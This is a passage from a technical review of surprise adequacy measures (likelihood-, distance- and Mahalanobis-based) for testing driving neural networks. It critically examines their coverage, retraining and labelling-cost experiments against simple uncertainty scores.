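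Another option is to keep only the first distance. Kim and colleagues reject plain distance because a trace can be far from one training trace and still lie in a crowded region. This objection is weaker if the tester measures the distance to the nearest training trace, since no other lies closer. However, a single odd training image could then make every input near it look familiar. Kim and colleagues apply DSA only to classifiers, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues also leave it out for steering models.

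### Mahalanobis-based surprise

LSA has to compare each new trace with every training trace. For the Udacity data, that makes about 570 million comparisons. For their work with Hyundai, Kim and colleagues therefore adopted a measure that summarises the training traces in advance, Mahalanobis distance-based surprise adequacy (MDSA):

$$\mathrm{MDSA}(x)=\sqrt{(a(x)-\mu)^{\mathsf T}S^{-1}(a(x)-\mu)}.$$

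Here $\mu$ is the mean of the training traces and $S$ is their covariance matrix, which contains each neuron's variance and the covariance of each pair of neurons. The tester calculates $\mu$ and the inverse $S^{-1}$ once. After that, each new image needs only a subtraction, two multiplications and a square root.

Multiplying by the inverse measures distance relative to the normal variation. Take two neurons with a mean of (0, 0), variances of 4 and 1, and a covariance of zero. The traces (4, 0) and (0, 4) both lie 4 units from the mean, but their scores differ:

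$$\sqrt{\frac{4^2}{4}+\frac{0^2}{1}}=2,\qquad \sqrt{\frac{0^2}{4}+\frac{4^2}{1}}=4.$$

The first neuron's standard deviation is 2, so an output of 4 is two standard deviations from its mean. The second neuron's standard deviation is 1, so the same output is four standard deviations away and much more unusual. (The formula printed in the 2023 paper leaves out the inversion. Taken literally, it would give 8 and 4, which reverses the ranking.)

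The measure also detects unusual combinations of outputs. Suppose both neurons have a variance of 1 and usually rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.8. The trace (2, 2) scores 2.1, but (2, -2) scores 6.3 because the neurons rarely move in opposite directions. Plain neuron coverage would miss this unusual combination, since outputs of 2 and -2 are equally common for each neuron on its own.

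MDSA can give an unfamiliar input a low score because it treats the training traces as a single cloud around one centre. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on every daytime image and -5 on every night image, with equal numbers of each. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 5. A dusk image with an output of 0 gets an MDSA of 0, the lowest possible score, although no training image produced a similar output. An ordinary daytime image scores 1. LSA correctly ranks the dusk image as less familiar. With curves of standard deviation 1, the dusk image scores 13.4 and the daytime image 1.6. For classifiers, calculating MDSA separately for each class reduces this problem, but a steering model has no ready-made groups.

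MDSA is much faster to calculate, though. On a classifier of house numbers, the 2023 paper reports 1,805 seconds for DSA, 325 for LSA and 16 for MDSA. With very large datasets, much of the time goes into running the training images through the network, which all three measures require. Using a random 10% of the training images often ranked the test images in nearly the same order as using all of them, and made the calculation about five times faster on average.

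The three measures usually agree fairly well. The rank correlation between LSA and MDSA was 0.94 on the house numbers, but the correlation between LSA and DSA was only 0.10 on a collection of small photographs. Kim, Feldt and Yoo recommend MDSA for general use because it is the fastest. For steering, the dusk example is a reason to check MDSA against LSA.

### From surprise scores to surprise coverage

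Surprise has no natural maximum, so Kim, Humbatova and colleagues do not count it as a coverage criterion by itself. To turn it into one, the tester sets an upper limit $U$ and divides the range from 0 to $U$ into $n$ equal intervals. Surprise coverage is the share of intervals that contain the score of at least one test image:

$$\mathrm{SC}(T)=\frac{1}{n}\left|\left\{i:\ \mathrm{SA}(x)\in\left(U\tfrac{i-1}{n},\,U\tfrac{i}{n}\right]\ \text{for at least one}\ x\in T\right\}\right|.$$

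$T$ is the test set, $i$ runs from 1 to $n$, and SA is the surprise measure the tester has chosen. Since LSA can be negative, the 2023 version also lets the tester set a lower limit other than 0.

Suppose the limit is 10 and there are five intervals, each 2 wide. Four test images have surprise scores of 1.2, 1.9, 3.4 and 9.0. The scores 1.2 and 1.9 fall into the first interval, 3.4 into the second, and 9.0 into the fifth, so the images cover three of the five intervals, or 60%. A fifth image with a score of 12 is above the limit and does not raise coverage, even if it is the only one that makes the network fail.

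Surprise coverage is monotonic, because a new image either reaches a new interval, which raises coverage by $1/n$, or leaves coverage unchanged. The order of the tests doesn't matter, because the score depends only on which intervals contain a value. Unlike NeuraL Coverage, surprise coverage has a fixed maximum of 100%.

These properties hold only while the network, the training data, the layer and the intervals stay the same. Suppose the tester adds an image with a score of 50 to the first four and raises the limit to 50 to include it. The intervals are now 10 wide, the original four images all fall into the first, and coverage drops from 60% to 40%. Retraining can also change coverage, because it changes the traces. If the tester adds surprising test images to the training data, those images are likely to become less surprising, and the same test set may then reach fewer intervals. A fall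 in coverage after retraining therefore does not show that the tests have become worse at finding faults.

An image has only one surprise score, so it can fill at most one interval, whereas in neuron coverage one image can cover hundreds of neurons. Kim and colleagues use 1,000 intervals, so full coverage needs at least 1,000 images. The 254 images that DeepTest's search produced for Chauffeur could fill at most 25.4% of them.

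Some intervals may also be impossible to reach. In the example with training outputs of 1, 2 and 3, the density is highest at 2, so no image can have an LSA below 1.22. If the first interval ran from 0 to 1, it would stay empty no matter how many images the tester tried. A score below 100% therefore does not necessarily mean useful tests are missing.

Keeping only one image from each interval shortens a test set without lowering its surprise coverage, but the discarded images may be unfamiliar for different reasons from the ones kept. For example, if two neurons have variances of 4 and 1, the traces (4, 0) and (0, 2) both have an MDSA of 2, although a different neuron produces the distance in each case. One image might show heavy rain and the other a tunnel, yet adding the second would not increase surprise coverage.

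### How the settings determine the score

The next table uses the same five surprise scores throughout (1.2, 1.9, 3.4, 9.0 and 12) and changes only the limit and the number of intervals.

| Upper limit | Number of intervals | Intervals reached | Surprise coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 15 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 20 | 5 | 2 | 40% |

Doubling the number of intervals halves coverage here. Raising the limit first increases coverage, because the image with a score of 12 now counts. Raising it further lowers coverage, because the wider intervals group more images together. A target such as "at least 70% surprise coverage" is therefore meaningful only if the tester also states these settings.

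Kim and colleagues chose their limits and interval counts by hand. For the same layer of Chauffeur, the original paper uses a range from 0 to 5, and the 2023 version uses a range from -70 to 0. For Dave-2, they lowered the limit from 150 to 80, and the coverage of the ordinary test images rose from 30% to 38.8%. The new limit may not explain the whole increase, because the k-multisection coverage of these images also changed between the papers.

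The choice of layer matters at least as much. On the digit recogniser, Kim and colleagues used LSA to separate ordinary images from adversarial ones made with the CW attack. The AUC was 99.6% with traces from a pooling layer, but only 38% with traces from the last hidden layer. A value below 50% means the adversarial images tended to be less surprising than the ordinary ones. In the 2023 experiments, the deepest layer gave the best result in only 17 of 57 cases, although researchers had often assumed it was the best choice.

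LSA's results also depend on chance differences in training. Weiss and colleagues trained 100 digit recognisers with the same design and training data, which differed only in random details of training. The AUC of LSA on adversarial images ranged from 0.88 to 0.96 across them. They advise calculating LSA on several trained copies and averaging the results. The average is steadier, but a car runs only one copy, and an image that is familiar to the others may still be unfamiliar to that one.

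Newer tools make surprise easier to calculate but do not settle these choices. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that runs LSA, DSA and several neuron-based criteria through the same interface. Users can set the layer and the variance threshold in a configuration file, and if they name no layer, the toolkit selects one automatically. Automatic selection makes results easier to repeat, but a tester still has to check whether surprise in that layer is related to steering mistakes.

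## What surprise scores show on steering models

Kim and colleagues first tried surprise coverage on Dave-2 and Chauffeur in a study that appeared as a preprint in 2018 and at a conference in 2019. They reran the experiments with new settings for their 2023 paper. Both times, they added altered images in steps to an ordinary test set and recorded how much coverage rose under each criterion.

### Coverage as altered images are added

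For Dave-2, Kim and colleagues started with the 5,614 Udacity test images and added 700 DeepXplore images at a time. The first batch had one black rectangle in each image, the second had several rectangles, and the third had changed lighting. The table shows the percentage coverage after each step. The first five rows are from the original study and the last two are from the rerun.

| Criterion | Ordinary images | One rectangle added | Several rectangles added | Lighting added |
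|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise coverage (likelihood-based) | 30 | 42 | 42 | 76 |
| Neuron coverage | 79.55 | 80.26 | 80.45 | 83.14 |
| k-multisection coverage | 33.53 | 35.15 | 35.91 | 37.94 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.51 | 5.29 | 5.32 | 6.60 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1.03 | 10.58 | 10.64 | 13.21 |
| Surprise coverage (likelihood-based), 2023 | 38.8 | 48.3 | 55.4 | 61.0 |
| Surprise coverage (Mahalanobis-based), 2023 | 45.2 | 56.1 | 64.4 | 73.5 |

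For Chauffeur, they added three sets of 1,000 images made with random DeepTest transformations. These did not include fog or rain because the public version of DeepTest did not support them at the time. Surprise coverage rose from 48.9% to 58.4%, and neuron coverage from 22.14% to 22.83%. In the rerun, surprise coverage rose from 47.2% to 55.8%, and neuron coverage from 27.22% to 28.10%.

The relit images produced three quarters of the rise in likelihood-based surprise coverage in the original Dave-2 study, but only a quarter in the rerun. One reason may be that the rerun used a smaller upper limit on surprise, which would exclude the most surprising relit images.

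The four original figures are also all even whole numbers. With the 1,000 intervals stated in the paper, each interval is worth 0.1 percentage points, so the figures need not be whole numbers. If there were only 50 intervals, each would be worth 2 points and every figure would be even, so the first run may have used fewer intervals than stated.

### Does a larger rise show a better criterion?

On Dave-2, surprise coverage rose by 46 percentage points. Neuron coverage rose by less than 4, but it started near 80% and had much less room to rise. In relative terms, neuron boundary coverage and strong neuron activation coverage rose the most, both growing about thirteenfold, while surprise coverage grew to two and a half times its starting value.

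Kim and colleagues designed the experiment to check that surprise coverage rises along with the older criteria, not to find the best criterion. If it didn't, it might be measuring something other than variety. They concluded that it rises with all of them except neuron coverage. This is weak evidence that surprise coverage measures variety, because adding images can't lower any of these criteria, so any two will tend to rise together whatever they measure.

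The experiment also lacks a control. Kim and colleagues did not add 700 more ordinary images to see how much coverage would have risen anyway. Chen and colleagues ran this kind of control for k-multisection coverage.

The coverage figures also don't show how many of the added images made Dave-2 steer badly. DeepXplore saves an image when its networks disagree, and the main Dave-2 copy may be the one that is right. Surprise coverage could also rise a lot without any new faults. If a tester darkened one road image in 700 tiny steps, the surprise scores would probably climb gradually and fall into many intervals, although all 700 images show the same scene and the model might steer correctly on most of them.

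Chen and colleagues' comparison of test sets of equal size provides better evidence. Kim and colleagues report that, of all the criteria in it, likelihood-based surprise coverage best tracked the proportion of adversarial inputs. However, seven of the nine networks were not steering models, so the overall ranking is only indirect evidence about Dave-2 and Chauffeur.

### Surprise and steering error

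The case for surprise scores depends on the claim that networks make more mistakes on surprising inputs. Kim and colleagues measured this only on image classifiers. For Chauffeur, the original study instead shows sample DeepTest images with low, medium and high surprise, and the more surprising ones are harder for a person to make out. The 2023 paper adds samples chosen by Mahalanobis-based surprise and a similar set for Dave-2, but neither paper reports steering error at different levels of surprise.

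Sample images cannot replace that measurement. DeepTest can apply several transformations to one image, and heavy distortion would make the image both harder for people to read and more surprising, whether or not the model's steering changed. People may also struggle with an image that the model handles well, for instance if the scene is blurred but the lane edges are still visible.

The missing experiment would take little work because every Udacity test image comes with the steering angle the driver applied. A tester could sort the 5,614 images by surprise, divide them into ten groups and calculate a model's mean squared error on each group. If the error rose steadily with surprise, surprise would be a useful guide to which new recordings to examine. The recorded angle is an imperfect oracle, but Kim and colleagues already used it to measure the models' overall error.

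Even on classifiers, a wrong answer does not always come with high surprise. On the digit recogniser, Kim and colleagues got a detection score (AUC) of only 37.96% for CW images when they used traces from the last hidden layer. A tester who picked the most surprising images would have picked mainly ordinary ones, even though the attack had altered the CW images to cause mistakes.

A small change of settings can reverse this result. In the 2023 paper, Kim and colleagues tested several variance cut-offs for dropping neurons from the trace, using the same layer of the digit recogniser. The score for CW images was 33.64% with their default cut-off, which removed 8 of the 128 neurons. It was 68.88% with all 128 neurons and 64.45% with a stricter cut-off that left 111. They used the same default cut-off for Dave-2 and Chauffeur, where there is no comparable check of its effect.

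### Retraining on surprising images

Kim and colleagues also tested whether surprise can help choose images for retraining. They defined four overlapping ranges of surprise: the lowest quarter of the scale, the lower half, the lower three quarters and the whole. From the generated images in each range, they drew 100 at random and trained the model on them for five more epochs (passes through the images). They then measured its performance on all the generated images of that type, and repeated this 20 times.

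According to the original study's abstract, this improved accuracy "by up to 77.5%". That is a relative gain on handwritten digits altered by FGSM, a simple one-step attack. Accuracy was 15.60% after retraining on images from the lowest quarter of the scale and 27.69% after retraining on images from the whole scale. (The running text misprints the second figure as 28.69%.) The gain is about 12 percentage points, and the better model still got more than 70% of the images wrong.

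That result used distance-based surprise, which does not work for steering. With likelihood-based surprise, the whole scale gave the worst of the four results on the same attack, 23.70%.

For Dave-2, the next table gives the mean squared error on each type of altered image after retraining guided by likelihood-based surprise.

| Images used for retraining | One rectangle, 2018 | Several, 2018 | Lighting, 2018 | One rectangle, 2023 | Several, 2023 | Lighting, 2023 |
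|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4212 | 0.0964 | 0.3822 | 0.1520 | 0.1290 | 0.2490 |
| Lowest quarter | 0.0586 | 0.0539 | 0.0573 | 0.0708 | 0.0649 | 0.0763 |
| Lower half | 0.0540 | 0.0562 | 0.0560 | 0.0804 | 0.0623 | 0.0668 |
| Lower three quarters | 0.0554 | 0.0544 | 0.0570 | 0.0759 | 0.0615 | 0.0616 |
| Whole scale | 0.0553 | 0.0561 | 0.0601 | 0.0589 | 0.0600 | 0.0602 |

In the original study, retraining greatly reduced the error on relit images and on images with one rectangle. The choice of range made almost no difference, since every range brought the error down to between 0.05 and just over 0.06. The whole scale was never the best choice, and it was the worst for lighting.

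The rerun reversed this, with the whole scale now best for all three types of image. It was also best for all three with Mahalanobis-based surprise. The differences are mostly small compared with the variation between runs. For images with one rectangle, the whole scale beat the lowest quarter by 0.012, but the lowest quarter's results had a standard deviation of about 0.026.

Drawing at random from the whole surprise scale is almost the same as drawing at random from all the generated images, since it leaves out only those beyond the limits. The 2023 figures therefore suggest that a nearly random choice works better than a choice restricted to less surprising images. Even a clear advantage for the whole scale would not show that surprise is a good guide to choosing images. All four ranges start at the bottom of the scale, so the experiment never tested retraining on only the most surprising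 images, which is what a tester would naturally do.

The extra training may also have reduced the error regardless of which images were used. Dave-2's error on ordinary test images was 0.09 before retraining, higher than its error on altered images afterwards. Kim and colleagues didn't train another copy for five more epochs on ordinary images, which would have isolated the effect of the altered ones. They also don't report the error on ordinary images after retraining, so the model may have got worse on them.

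Kim and colleagues concluded in their original study that surprise can guide retraining, but they were more cautious in their 2023 paper. Retraining on images from the whole surprise scale gave the best result in 39 of 66 combinations of model, surprise measure and type of altered image, but the gains were often small and followed no consistent pattern. The researchers warn against using surprise alone to choose images, because an image can be unlike the training data without being what the model most needs to learn. Neither retraining experiment included Chauffeur, because the team could not resume its training.

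### What other researchers could reproduce

In 2021, Weiss and colleagues reviewed the first 105 citations of the original study and found 15 papers that used surprise in experiments. Seven of these used it as a baseline for a new method, and the new method generally did better. Weiss and colleagues point out that the new methods mostly had other purposes, such as ranking inputs, and that surprise remained one of the few criteria for judging a whole test set.

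A replication on handwritten digits reproduced part of the original study's results. Like Kim and colleagues' detection experiments, it tested whether surprise scores could identify altered images, but not whether they were linked to the network's mistakes. It therefore supports surprise only as a detector of unusual inputs.

Most of their other work made surprise faster to calculate. Their program for distance-based surprise was up to 33 times as fast as the original. They also compared three ways of using only part of the training data: drawing images at random, keeping the least surprising ones to avoid outliers, and dropping near-duplicates. Random drawing is the simplest, and it worked about as well as the others. With a third of the training images, distance-based surprise detected adversarial digits almost as well as before, with a drop of less than one percentage point.

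Kim and colleagues also tested random sampling of the training data on the steering models. With 10% of the data, likelihood-based surprise ranked the Dave-2 test images almost as it did with all the data (rank correlation 0.92), and took 9 seconds instead of 68. For Chauffeur, the correlation was 0.97 and the time fell from 92 seconds to 34. Mahalanobis-based surprise kept correlations of 0.99 or higher, but it took less than 0.2 seconds even with all the data, so sampling saves almost no time.

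A high overall correlation can hide changes among the few images at the top of the ranking, which are the ones a tester would look at. Random sampling is also likely to leave few or no images of rare scenes. If 10 of 100,000 training images show a snowy road, a 10% sample will contain about one of them. A new snowy image could then look much more surprising than it should, and the tester might pay for a label that adds little.

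### Comparison with simple uncertainty scores

A classifier usually ends with a step called softmax, which outputs a probability for each class. If the highest probability is low, the prediction is uncertain. The simplest uncertainty score is 1 minus the highest probability. Another, DeepGini, is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. Both can be computed without the training data. For an image with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the first score is 0.1 and DeepGini is 0.185. For probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, they are 0.6 and 0.655.

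Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, compared these scores with surprise and neuron coverage. They tested 39 ways of ordering test inputs on classifiers of digits, clothing, small photographs and film reviews, and trained each classifier 100 times to average out chance differences. To judge an ordering, they used the average percentage of faults detected (APFD):

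$$\mathrm{APFD}=1-\frac{o_1+\dots+o_m}{nm}+\frac{1}{2n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs, $m$ the number the network gets wrong, and $o_1,\dots,o_m$ their positions in the ordering. If the network gets 2 of 10 images wrong and they come first and second, the APFD is 1 - 3/20 + 1/20, or 90%. If they come fifth and sixth, it is 50%, the average for a random order.

| Test set | Distance-based surprise | Likelihood-based surprise | Mahalanobis-based surprise | 1 minus highest probability |
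|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 92.5% | 87.5% | 89.9% | 98.2% |
| Digits, with corrupted images | 69.7% | 65.1% | 68.6% | 88.1% |
| Clothing | 76.7% | 61.0% | 64.3% | 86.4% |
| Clothing, with corrupted images | 71.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 72.3% |
| Small photographs | 61.2% | 49.8% | 56.1% | 70.8% |
| Small photographs, with corrupted images | 57.9% | 47.3% | 53.0% | 68.8% |
| Film reviews | 66.2% | 55.8% | 65.8% | 73.5% |
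| Film reviews, with corrupted text | 65.2% | 56.1% | 64.1% | 68.9% |

The simplest uncertainty score beat all three surprise measures on every test set. It was also much faster, taking about 1 second on the digits, compared with 1,060 seconds for distance-based surprise. DeepGini did no better than the simple score. Ordering inputs directly by surprise often worked better than ordering them by how much surprise coverage they added, probably because covering every interval of surprise also means choosing unsurprising inputs.

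An earlier comparison had used adversarial examples, which often change an image just enough to make a wrong class the most probable. The probabilities of the top classes are then close together, so uncertainty scores detect these images easily. To avoid favouring uncertainty scores, Weiss and Tonella used noise, blur and similar corruptions instead. DeepGini's score on digits fell from over 98% in the earlier study to 87.8%, but it was still well above the surprise scores.

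None of the models in the comparison steers, but the results are still discouraging for steering models. Distance-based surprise performed best, but it doesn't work on steering models. Weiss and Tonella calculated the other two measures separately for each class, which a tester cannot do for Dave-2. Even with that advantage, likelihood-based surprise ordered the small photographs no better than chance.

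Surprise did better in retraining, where distance-based surprise and the simple uncertainty scores performed about equally well, with no statistically significant difference. Weiss and Tonella also compared the methods with random selection, which Kim and colleagues had not done in their experiments. In Weiss and Tonella's main results, no method beat random selection by more than about 1.5 percentage points.

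Newer comparisons also show that surprise is not the best way to find mistakes. In *MetaSel*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2025) tested their own method and ten existing ones on 68 image classifiers they had adapted to new conditions, such as noise or changed brightness. Their detailed results for moderate changes cover 92 combinations of classifier and labelling budget, and a surprise measure was never the best existing method. They took the traces from the deepest layer, which Kim and colleagues had found best in fewer than a third of cases, so another layer might have narrowed the gap. The speed argument against surprise has weakened, however, because Mahalanobis-based surprise took 1.1 seconds on the digits, almost as little as the simplest uncertainty score.

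Surprise may still detect inputs that some uncertainty scores miss. In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that scores based on the gap between the two most likely classes find inputs that lie between those classes but can miss strange inputs on which the network is confident. Scores that measure how untypical an input is of the training data have the opposite weakness, and the paper includes the highest-probability score in this group. Its method measures both ambiguity and untypicality, and came first in 14 of 18 comparisons with 23 other methods. Again, all the models were classifiers, and the half of the method that measures ambiguity needs competing classes.

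### Uncertainty without classes

These scores are calculated from class probabilities, which Dave-2 does not have. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) lists methods that work for such models. One is to train several copies of the network and measure how much their outputs differ. Another is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same image through one network many times while randomly switching off neurons.

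Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, applied this idea to a close relative of a steering model. TaxiNet looks at a runway image and estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading deviates from it. They trained it on 40,000 images from a flight simulator. For a model like this, the uncertainty score is the variance of the outputs over $T$ runs:

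$$\mathrm{Var}(x)\approx\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(x)^2-\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(x)\right)^2,$$

where $f_t(x)$ is the output for image $x$ on run $t$. If a steering model outputs 2, 2.5, 1.5, 2 and 2 degrees on five runs, the variance is 0.1. If it outputs -6, 5, -4, 6 and -1 degrees, the variance is 22.8, and the image deserves a closer look.

Byun and colleagues compared dropout, softmax and distance-based surprise on digit images, and all three ranked misclassified inputs first about equally well. Only dropout also suits a model like TaxiNet, so their study cannot show whether surprise or uncertainty better predicts steering errors. To find out, a tester would have to compare dropout with likelihood-based or Mahalanobis-based surprise on the same steering model.

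Dropout can estimate uncertainty only if the network has dropout layers, and it needs many runs per image. Training several copies of the network removes the need for dropout layers, and DeepXplore's three Dave-2 variants already form a small group of this kind. But these methods mainly detect what the model has not learned well. At a fork where the recorded drivers split evenly, every copy may learn to steer between the two roads. The variance would then be low, so uncertainty would be no better than surprise at flagging the image.

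## Surprise in road-scene segmentation

In their study with Hyundai, Kim and colleagues compared surprise with the size of a segmentation model's errors, a comparison the steering experiments did not make. They wanted to find out whether engineers could use surprise to find the images a model handles badly before anyone had labelled them, so that people could label only those images.

### What a label costs

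Labelling an image pixel by pixel took 10.1 minutes for COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, while naming what the image contained took 4.1 seconds (Fernández-Moreno, Guerrero and colleagues, 2026, *Speeding up the annotation process in semantic segmentation industrial applications*).

Extending Kim and colleagues' estimate from Google's price list to their own data gives a labeling cost of about $29,000 to $57,000 for the 2,186 images in the first test set, and roughly $0.9 million to $1.8 million for the 70,532 images that Hyundai collected later. Boxes drawn around objects are much cheaper. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) cites an Amazon service's price of 3.6 cents per box, whereas Google charged 87 cents for one worker to label one segment.

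Automatic labelling has since reduced this work. Some and Namboodiri (2025), in *Can Unsupervised Segmentation Reduce Annotation Costs for Video Semantic Segmentation?*, tested it on the Cityscapes driving videos, where each clip has one hand-labelled frame. They kept a third of these frames and used SAM 2, a general-purpose segmentation model, to carry the labels over to two other frames in the same clip. A network trained on this mixture reached a mean IoU of 74.48, compared with 75.65 when people had labelled every training frame.

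Labels like these are riskier for testing than for training. SAM 2 tracks only the objects in the hand-labelled frame, so a car that drives into view later gets no label. If the model under test also misses the car, the comparison shows no error. A person can correct the machine-made labels, which still saves time. Fernández-Moreno and colleagues cut labelling from 170 hours to 37 this way on microscope images of steel, but they did not try it on road scenes.

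### From pixels to a score for each image

Kim and colleagues calculate surprise for single pixels first. Because the Hyundai model classifies coarse grid cells while people label individual pixels, they take the layer of features just before the classification step and enlarge it to full size. Every pixel then has a feature vector, which serves as its activation trace. The procedure is as follows:

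1. Draw 10,000 training images at random, and sample 100 pixels of each class from every image that contains it. This gives between 265,000 and a million vectors per class.
2. Keep 10,000 vectors per class. Use them as the training traces for likelihood-based or Mahalanobis-based surprise.
3. Run the model on a new, unlabelled image and sample 1,000 pixels from each class it predicts.
4. Score each sampled pixel against the training vectors of its predicted class.
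5. Average the pixel scores to get one score per class for that image. For a group of classes, such as white, blue and yellow lane lines, put the class scores on a common scale and average them.

The model labels the new pixels itself, whereas people labeled the training pixels, and this helps the score detect the model's mistakes. For example, if the model labels a dark shadow as a vehicle, step 4 compares the shadow with real vehicles, so the surprise is likely to be high.

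The 1,000 pixels contain less information than 1,000 independent samples would, because each grid cell covers 64 pixels and neighbouring pixels therefore have very similar vectors. A vehicle that fills 6,400 pixels covers only about 100 cells.

### How closely surprise follows segmentation quality

Kim and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between surprise and IoU across the first test set. If the model does worse on surprising images, the correlation should be negative.

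| Class or group | Images | Likelihood-based surprise | Mahalanobis-based surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 2,186 | -0.715 | -0.718 |
| Vehicles | 972 | -0.639 | -0.556 |
| Road markers | 1,022 | -0.592 | -0.608 |
| Lanes | 2,169 | -0.500 | -0.456 |
| Void | 1,058 | -0.214 | -0.224 |

The void class covers everything outside the road, and Kim and colleagues expected a weak result for it because those areas have no consistent appearance. For vehicles, an image's rank by likelihood-based surprise accounts for about 41% of the variation in its rank by IoU. This is much better evidence than the sample images for Chauffeur, and it comes from a manufacturer's own model and recordings.

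The Mahalanobis-based measure is also fast enough for routine use. It processed 54,980 pixels a second, compared with 249 for the likelihood-based measure. With five classes per frame and 24 frames a second, scoring an hour of video would take a little over two hours instead of 20 days. The two measures ranked images almost identically, with correlations above 0.98 in every class, but the faster one followed vehicle IoU less closely.

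It is less clear that unfamiliarity causes the low IoU. The most surprising images showed complex shadows, several vehicles or strong headlights at night, while the least surprising ones mostly showed empty road. Crowded scenes are harder to segment even when the training set contains many of them.

Object size could also produce part of the correlation. Suppose the model draws every vehicle one pixel too small on each side. A vehicle of 100 by 100 pixels then gets an IoU of 0.96, but one of 10 by 10 pixels gets only 0.64. Small vehicles may also look more surprising, because their grid cells mix vehicle and background. A tester could check this by ranking the images by the number of predicted vehicle pixels, which takes almost no extra work. The model's class probabilities would be another easy comparison, and a useful one because simple uncertainty scores beat surprise on image classifiers.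 Kim and colleagues compared the two surprise measures only with each other.

In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) measured familiarity outside the segmentation network. They used Grounding DINO, a large model trained on varied images, to extract features from German street scenes, and estimated the density of those features. They then ran segmentation networks trained on the German scenes on images of Indian roads. One network's mean IoU was 43.58 on all the Indian images, 46.86 on the more familiar half and 49.38 on the most familiar quarter. Two other networks showed the same pattern. Familiarity therefore helps predict segmentation accuracy here too, but discarding three quarters of the images raised mean IoU by less than six points, so most of the errors remained.

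The segmentation network's own features were much worse than Grounding DINO at recognising unfamiliar images. Keser and colleagues scored images by their distance to the nearest training images in the network's feature space. This score had an AUC of 0.68 for real obstacles on the road, 0.57 for artificial fog and 0.42 for artificial rain, while the Grounding DINO score reached at least 0.95 on all three. Li, Lu and colleagues found a similar weakness in a classifier whose features for dogs overlapped with those for cats.

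Unlabelled images can also help train a segmentation network to detect its own errors. Williams, De Martini and colleagues (2024) trained such a network in *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* and tested it in three settings, from dense city streets to off-road driving. In the hardest setting, it beat methods based on uncertainty or unfamiliarity by up to 10.7% in AUC.

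### Leaving half the images unlabelled

To estimate the possible savings, Kim and colleagues pretended not to have labels for the images with the lowest Mahalanobis-based surprise. They accepted the model's segmentation of those images as correct, then used the real labels to count how often it was wrong. They counted an image as wrong for a class if its IoU for that class was below a chosen threshold.

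When up to half the images were left unlabelled, fewer than 5% of the skipped ones had an IoU below 0.5 for vehicles, lanes or road markers. For the 972 images with vehicles, this is at most 24 of the 486 skipped. The paper concludes that using surprise to choose which images to label can save 30 to 50% of the labelling cost with negligible effect on the evaluation.

The strength of this result depends on what share of all vehicle images had an IoU below 0.5. If 20% did, using surprise to choose which images to skip would have cut the failure rate among the skipped images to a quarter of what random skipping would give. If only 6% did, random skipping would have been nearly as good. The threshold also matters, because an IoU of 0.5 is low for a vehicle and the share of problem images grew as Kim and colleagues raised the threshold towards 0.9.

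Skipping labels also makes the model look better than it is, because every skipped image counts as perfect. When Kim and colleagues skipped 40% of the images, the actual IoU for vehicles in those images averaged about 0.9. Treating it as 1 raises the average over all images by about 0.04. This error is acceptable for a rough progress check but could hide a real difference between two versions of a model. Labelling a small random sample of the skipped images would let engineers estimate the error and correct for it.

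The 24 possible problem images are a more serious safety concern. The model failed on them even though their surprise scores were low, so nobody examines them under this procedure.

### Choosing images for retraining

For the retraining experiment, Kim and colleagues used the larger second collection. They trained a base model on 16,750 random images and then added images that each had more than 1,000 vehicle pixels. They chose these images from the 30% with the most surprising vehicles, from the 30% with the least surprising vehicles, or at random. The table shows the IoU for vehicle bodies on 10,000 test images. The base model scored 0.3831.

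| Images added | High surprise | Low surprise | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,675 | 0.4329 | 0.4305 | 0.4246 |
| 3,375 | 0.4253 | 0.4397 | 0.4269 |
| 5,025 | 0.4392 | 0.4359 | 0.4417 |

High-surprise images gave the highest IoU by a narrow margin when few images were added, low-surprise images did at the medium size, and random images did at the largest. Each figure comes from a single training run. Doubling the number of high-surprise images from 1,675 to 3,375 lowered the IoU by 0.0076, which is three times their lead over low-surprise images in the first row. More relevant data should not normally lower the IoU, so chance differences between runs are probably large enough to determine which type of image scored highest in every row.

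The same choices gave the best results for vehicle wheels, but those figures come from the same ten models, so they are not independent evidence. More clearly, all nine additions raised the IoU by at least 0.04, so adding images with many vehicles helped regardless of their surprise.

Kim and colleagues tentatively suggest that high surprise matters when few images are added, and that variety among the new images matters more as their number grows. Results from Some and Namboodiri support the point about variety. They kept the training set at about 2,980 frames but took more frames from each of fewer clips, using SAM 2 to label the extra frames. Mean IoU fell from 74.48 with three frames per clip to 63.70 with eleven. Poor automatic labels are unlikely to explain the drop, because a network trained only on SAM 2's labels, with two frames per clip, scored 74.84. Variety is hard to select for,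 however. Choosing the clips with the most movement between frames did no better than choosing clips at random.

*From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida, 2026) reports a more careful experiment that also counts against choosing images by unfamiliarity alone. It tested object detection, in which a model draws a box around each object and names its class, on driving images from the BDD100K dataset and everyday images from COCO. All methods started from the same model, trained on 5% of the images, and added 5% at a time up to 25%. One method chose the images whose internal features were rarest. The paper's own method used internal features to predict which boxes were wrong and weighted each type of error by its effect on the detector's score. The table shows mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well a detector finds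 objects and places their boxes, averaged over the whole process.

| Experiment | Random | Rarest features | Predicted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, first run | 13.31 | 12.88 | 13.93 |
| Driving, second run | 13.18 | 12.13 | 13.25 |
| Everyday images, first run | 15.96 | 15.23 | 15.84 |
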